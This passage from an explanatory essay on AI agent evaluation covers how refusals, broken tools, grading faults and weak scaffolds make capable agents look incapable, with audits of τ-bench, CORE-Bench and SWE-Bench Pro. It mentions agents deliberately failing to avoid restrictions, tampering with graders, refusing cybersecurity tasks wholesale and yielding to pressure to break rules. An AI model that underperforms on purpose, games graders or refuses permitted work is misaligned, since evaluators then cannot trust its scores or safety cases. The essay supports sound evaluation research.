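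The company also has to check how much of the delay comes from its own order system. Suppose a typical run without notes looks up 60 old orders at 10 seconds each, so the lookups alone take 10 minutes. If a new order system answered in one second, the lookups would take one minute, and many more of these runs might meet the deadline. The agent would still be doing 60 lookups to replace one line in its notes, so the number of lookups is the better evidence that it is working around a missing skill. The 15-minute scores show how much this workaround matters to customers with the current order system.

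## Checking that a failure means the skill is missing

An agent that has the target skill can still fail a task because it runs out of time, its tools break, or the grader rejects its correct answer. So although a pass shows that the agent had at least one way to succeed, a failure doesn't show that it had none. Claiming that an agent lacks a skill takes at least as much evidence as claiming that it has the skill, because the evaluator has to rule out other explanations for the failure.

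Safety decisions often rest on claims that a model lacks a skill. A developer that releases a model with light safeguards because it failed a set of hacking tasks is assuming that it lacks the skill to do them. If the model does have the skill, it will be released without the safeguards people need. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, notes that evaluation results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case.

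### What can make a capable agent fail

Refusals are the clearest documented example of a model failing for a reason other than missing skill. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 logs from nine models, each run ten times on 71 cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of one model's logs were around 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually typed into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers concluded that they could not judge the model's ability on tasks it had not attempted. A pass rate alone would have counted those refusals as ordinary failures.

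Other models in the study started work and then gave up, declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. These runs are harder to classify because giving up early may be a real weakness, or it may disappear if the prompt tells the agent to continue. UK AISI did not test which is true. The logs also showed that two models barely used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

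Missing or broken tools are another common cause of failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, though agents may have caused some of those errors by misusing working tools. Too little computer memory can also cause failures, but the effect is smaller. When Anthropic gave agents five times as much memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, scores rose by 1.54 percentage points.

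Instructions can conflict. Kirgis and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. Graders can also be stricter than the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space where the hidden test required two.

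An agent that has the skill can still fail because its token budget is too small or its prompt or scaffold is poor. It may also fail deliberately, for instance if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions on its use.

### A taxonomy from run logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't detect most of these problems without reading run logs. They read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks, compared what they found with reports from organisations that test AI models for safety, and sorted the problems by the conclusion each one undermines:

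| Conclusion | What can undermine it |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the agent's capability | *Score too high:* looking up the answers, shortcuts, tampering with the grader. *Score too low:* deliberate failure, missing tools, grading faults, refusals |
| The capability will be useful in real work | Poor scaffolds, tight budgets, obstacles such as pop-ups that stop every agent, partial progress that earns no credit, passing work of poor quality |
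| The agent is safe to deploy | Costly actions, broken rules, dangerous reasoning behind a correct result |

The examples come from published incidents, so the taxonomy shows what can go wrong but not how often.

The paper also sets out four principles for analysing logs. Evaluators should decide which conclusion they are checking, because this determines how much evidence they need. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, but an estimate of how many failures are false will be wrong if the analysis misses cases or raises false alarms. Evaluators should also make sure that the logs contain everything a judge will need, including the full instructions. They should turn a vague question such as "why did the agent fail?" into written conditions, and compare the resulting labels with human judgements on logs that they did not use to write the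 conditions. Finally, they should count how often a behaviour occurs in both passing and failing runs before treating it as a cause. If tool errors are just as common in passing runs, they probably don't explain the failures.

### How τ-bench understated its agents

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using results from 13 models. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded and tasks on which stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, because both patterns suggest a faulty task. They wrote a rubric based on these cases, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply it to the logs, and then checked every task by hand.

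The researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's own policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, tools or grading, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. When they dropped all 25 tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The average agent reliably passed about the same number of tasks before the correction (20.8% of 50, or 10.4) as after it (40% of 25, or 10). The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that the agents can do twice as much as people thought. They reliably passed almost none of the tasks that the researchers removed, so half of the benchmark provided very little information about what they could do. It is not known whether the agents would pass 40% of the flawed tasks after a repair, but repairing and rerunning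 those tasks would answer this.

The corrected score could also be too high. Under the rubric, the judging models assessed only runs marked as failures, so they could not find tasks that agents passed undeservedly. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the customer presses for something that the policy forbids. The right response to many of these is presumably to change nothing, so the agent that sends empty replies might pass them too.

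Reviewers also disagreed about which tasks were flawed. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the list of Kirgis and colleagues. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 12 that the human reviewers considered sound. It flagged those 12 on the basis of failed runs, so an evaluator who trusted it and deleted them too would probably have raised the score further for no good reason.

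Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but in the same logs GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed it to break the rules.

### Tracing scoring errors to their source

Kirgis and colleagues report, as one example of a grading fault, that overly strict confidence intervals lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, reports that changing the scaffold also raised the score. The model's score rose from 42% with the developers' standard scaffold to 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and then to 95% after corrections to the grading.

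The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave identical results, the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding errors. Some other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The developers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one because its dataset was no longer online. The 17 points therefore came from several faults, and the scaffold had lowered the model's score by about twice as much as all of them together.

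These faults were hard to see when the best agents scored about 20%. Some appeared only when an agent solved a task by a correct method that the developers had not expected. A grader that worked well for earlier agents may therefore be too strict for newer ones.

Another of the paper's examples is a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks from the research organisation METR. Kirgis and colleagues cite a post by METR on X for this. Anthropic describes what may be the same fault, in which some METR tasks asked agents to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instruction failed, and models that ignored it did better.

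METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a broader revision that removed 15 tasks, changed 53 and added 73. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or agents could easily exploit a shortcut. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new tasks and random noise account for some of these changes, but the results show that revising tasks does not always raise every score.

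### From failed runs to a claim about the skill

An evaluator who wants to claim that a skill is missing could proceed as follows:

1. Read a random sample of failed runs, and some runs of every task that no agent passed. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken.
2. Assign each failure a cause, and allow "unclear" as an answer.
3. Repair the faults and rerun the affected tasks for every agent in the comparison.
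4. Give the agent every component of the task except the target skill, and see whether it still fails.
5. Improve the prompt and scaffold until further changes bring no gains.

The sample in the first step has to be large enough for its purpose. If an evaluator reads 30 failed runs and finds no refusals, up to a tenth of all failures could still be refusals.

In the notes benchmark, the fourth step might mean opening the right customer's order for the agent and filling in the refund form except for the amount, so that the agent only has to find the amount in its notes. If it still entered the wrong amount, the problem would almost certainly be in how it wrote or used its notes. A second test could give the agent the amount and leave it the rest of the work, much as the revealed-secrets run did in *EnactToM*. This would show whether the problem lies in the rest of the task. An agent that passes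 both tests but fails the full task may have every ability it needs and be unable to combine them.

The last step, elicitation, is to look for the best performance an agent is capable of. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this. Its researchers try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set, restarting runs when the infrastructure breaks. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether any passes came from shortcuts. The process takes at least one or two weeks. Separate development tasks are important because a prompt tuned on the test tasks could raise the score without making the agent any better at other tasks.

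The best scaffold differs from model to model. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it than with the standard scaffold. The developers were unsure why. One guess was that newer Claude models are better tuned to Claude Code, and another was that detailed instructions written for weaker models hinder stronger ones.

It is also hard to know when the gains have stopped. About a week after Opus 4.5's 42% was made public, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, showed the developers that another scaffold did far better. Evaluators who claim that an agent lacks a skill should therefore state which scaffolds, prompts and budgets they tried. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually do better at large budgets, so trying only the budgets that suited older models is a growing problem.

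### The outages in the notes example

Suppose the company in our invented example reads the logs of all 180 failed runs and finds that the order system was down in 30 of them. The agent could not have issued a refund in those 30 runs, so they are not evidence about its notes. Excluding them raises the pass rate from 64% (320 of 500 runs) to 68% (320 of 470).

This assumes that the outages interrupted runs at random. If they mostly interrupted long runs on difficult tasks, the agent would have failed many of those runs anyway, and 68% would be too high. Rerunning the 30 would give a success rate for the full set, which must lie between 64%, if the agent failed all of them, and 70%, if it passed them all.

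The company should also look for outages in the passing runs. Suppose the system went down briefly in 20 of them, and the agent waited and tried again. A rule that excludes runs with an outage should exclude these 20 as well as the 30 failures, which leaves 300 passes in 450 runs, or 67%. Excluding only the failures would credit the agent for its recoveries without counting the times it didn't recover.

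### Repairing failures alone

An evaluator who corrects false failures but never checks the passes can only raise the score. This mistake is natural because a developer has much more reason to investigate a disappointing result than a pleasing one. The size of the bias depends on how often the grader errs in each direction.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an estimate of both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had a language model judge the work of ten agents on 30 randomly chosen tasks. By its judgement, the graders in SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. Datacurve has an interest in the result, but the figures are useful for an illustration. With those error rates, two invented agents would score as follows:

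| Invented agent | Tasks truly solved | Score before repairs | Score after repairing failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 49% | 63% |
| Weak | 10% | 15% | 18% |

For the strong agent, 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.085 gives the first score of about 49%. Repairing the false failures brings the score closer to the agent's true success rate, though slightly above it. The weak agent's score was already too high, and the repair raises it further. About 43% of its passes would then be undeserved, because it submits so many wrong solutions that the grader could accept.

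The opposite bias is possible too. For the main analysis in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had the software's maintainers review only the AI agents' repairs that had passed the automatic grader, and counted all the others as rejected. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers would have turned down nearly half of the passing repairs. METR argued that it was fairly reasonable to assume that the grader had rejected no correct repairs, because people had screened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its audit showing that many of those tests reject correct repairs, so the agents' true acceptance rate was probably somewhat higher than the study implies.

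In the notes example, the leftover answer file described earlier accounted for 25 undeserved passes. Correcting for both the file and the outages leaves 295 passes in 470 runs, or 63%, which is close to the original score. Correcting only for the outages would have given 68%.

### What zero successes can show

Even when every failure is genuine, an agent that never succeeded may still have some chance of success. If its true success rate is p, the probability that it fails n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this probability 5%:

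p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 runs, p is 4.9%, so an agent that fails all 60 could still have a true success rate of up to about 5%. The approximation 3/n also gives 5%.

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent, and often they aren't. In an example from Anthropic, several runs fail because the test computer has too little memory. Sixty failures with the same cause are closer to one observation than to sixty, so the formula would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

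The limit also applies only to the tasks, scaffold and budget tested. Sixty failures with a poor scaffold show that the agent rarely succeeds with that scaffold, but set no limit on what the same model could do with a better one.

The notes company would be wrong to apply the formula to the 20 tasks that its agent never passed. It picked those tasks because every run had failed, and some may have been included because of bad luck or the outages, so their 100 failed runs don't show that the success rate is below 3%. To set a fair limit, the company would need new runs of the same tasks.

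### Would better benchmarks make log reading unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues agree that a properly built benchmark would avoid many of these problems, but they argue that fixing benchmarks can't replace reading logs, because nobody can foresee everything an agent will do on a long task.

After researchers found faults in the original SWE-bench, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later found many flawed tests among those 500, and in February 2026 it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, so the tasks they passed must have included some that OpenAI considered broken, amounting to at least a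 tenth of the benchmark.

Better construction clearly helps, though. According to Datacurve's judge, the graders in DeepSWE rejected only 1.1% of correct solutions and accepted 0.3% of incorrect ones. If those figures are accurate, people who use DeepSWE have far fewer grading errors to find in the logs. But designers find out whether a benchmark is any good by reading runs. Datacurve got its figures by examining what agents had submitted, and OpenAI's audit also relied on models' attempts and records of their failures.

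A more serious objection is cost, since long logs are expensive to read and the money could pay for more tasks or runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs, though they don't measure this. They are surely right when a fault is common, because more runs would only repeat it. Once a benchmark has passed several careful audits, reading a small sample of logs from each new agent may be enough.

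That sample would still be necessary with a perfect benchmark, because some false failures aren't caused by the tasks. A model may refuse, a server may go down, or a scaffold may suit one model and hinder another, and these problems can change with each new agent tested.
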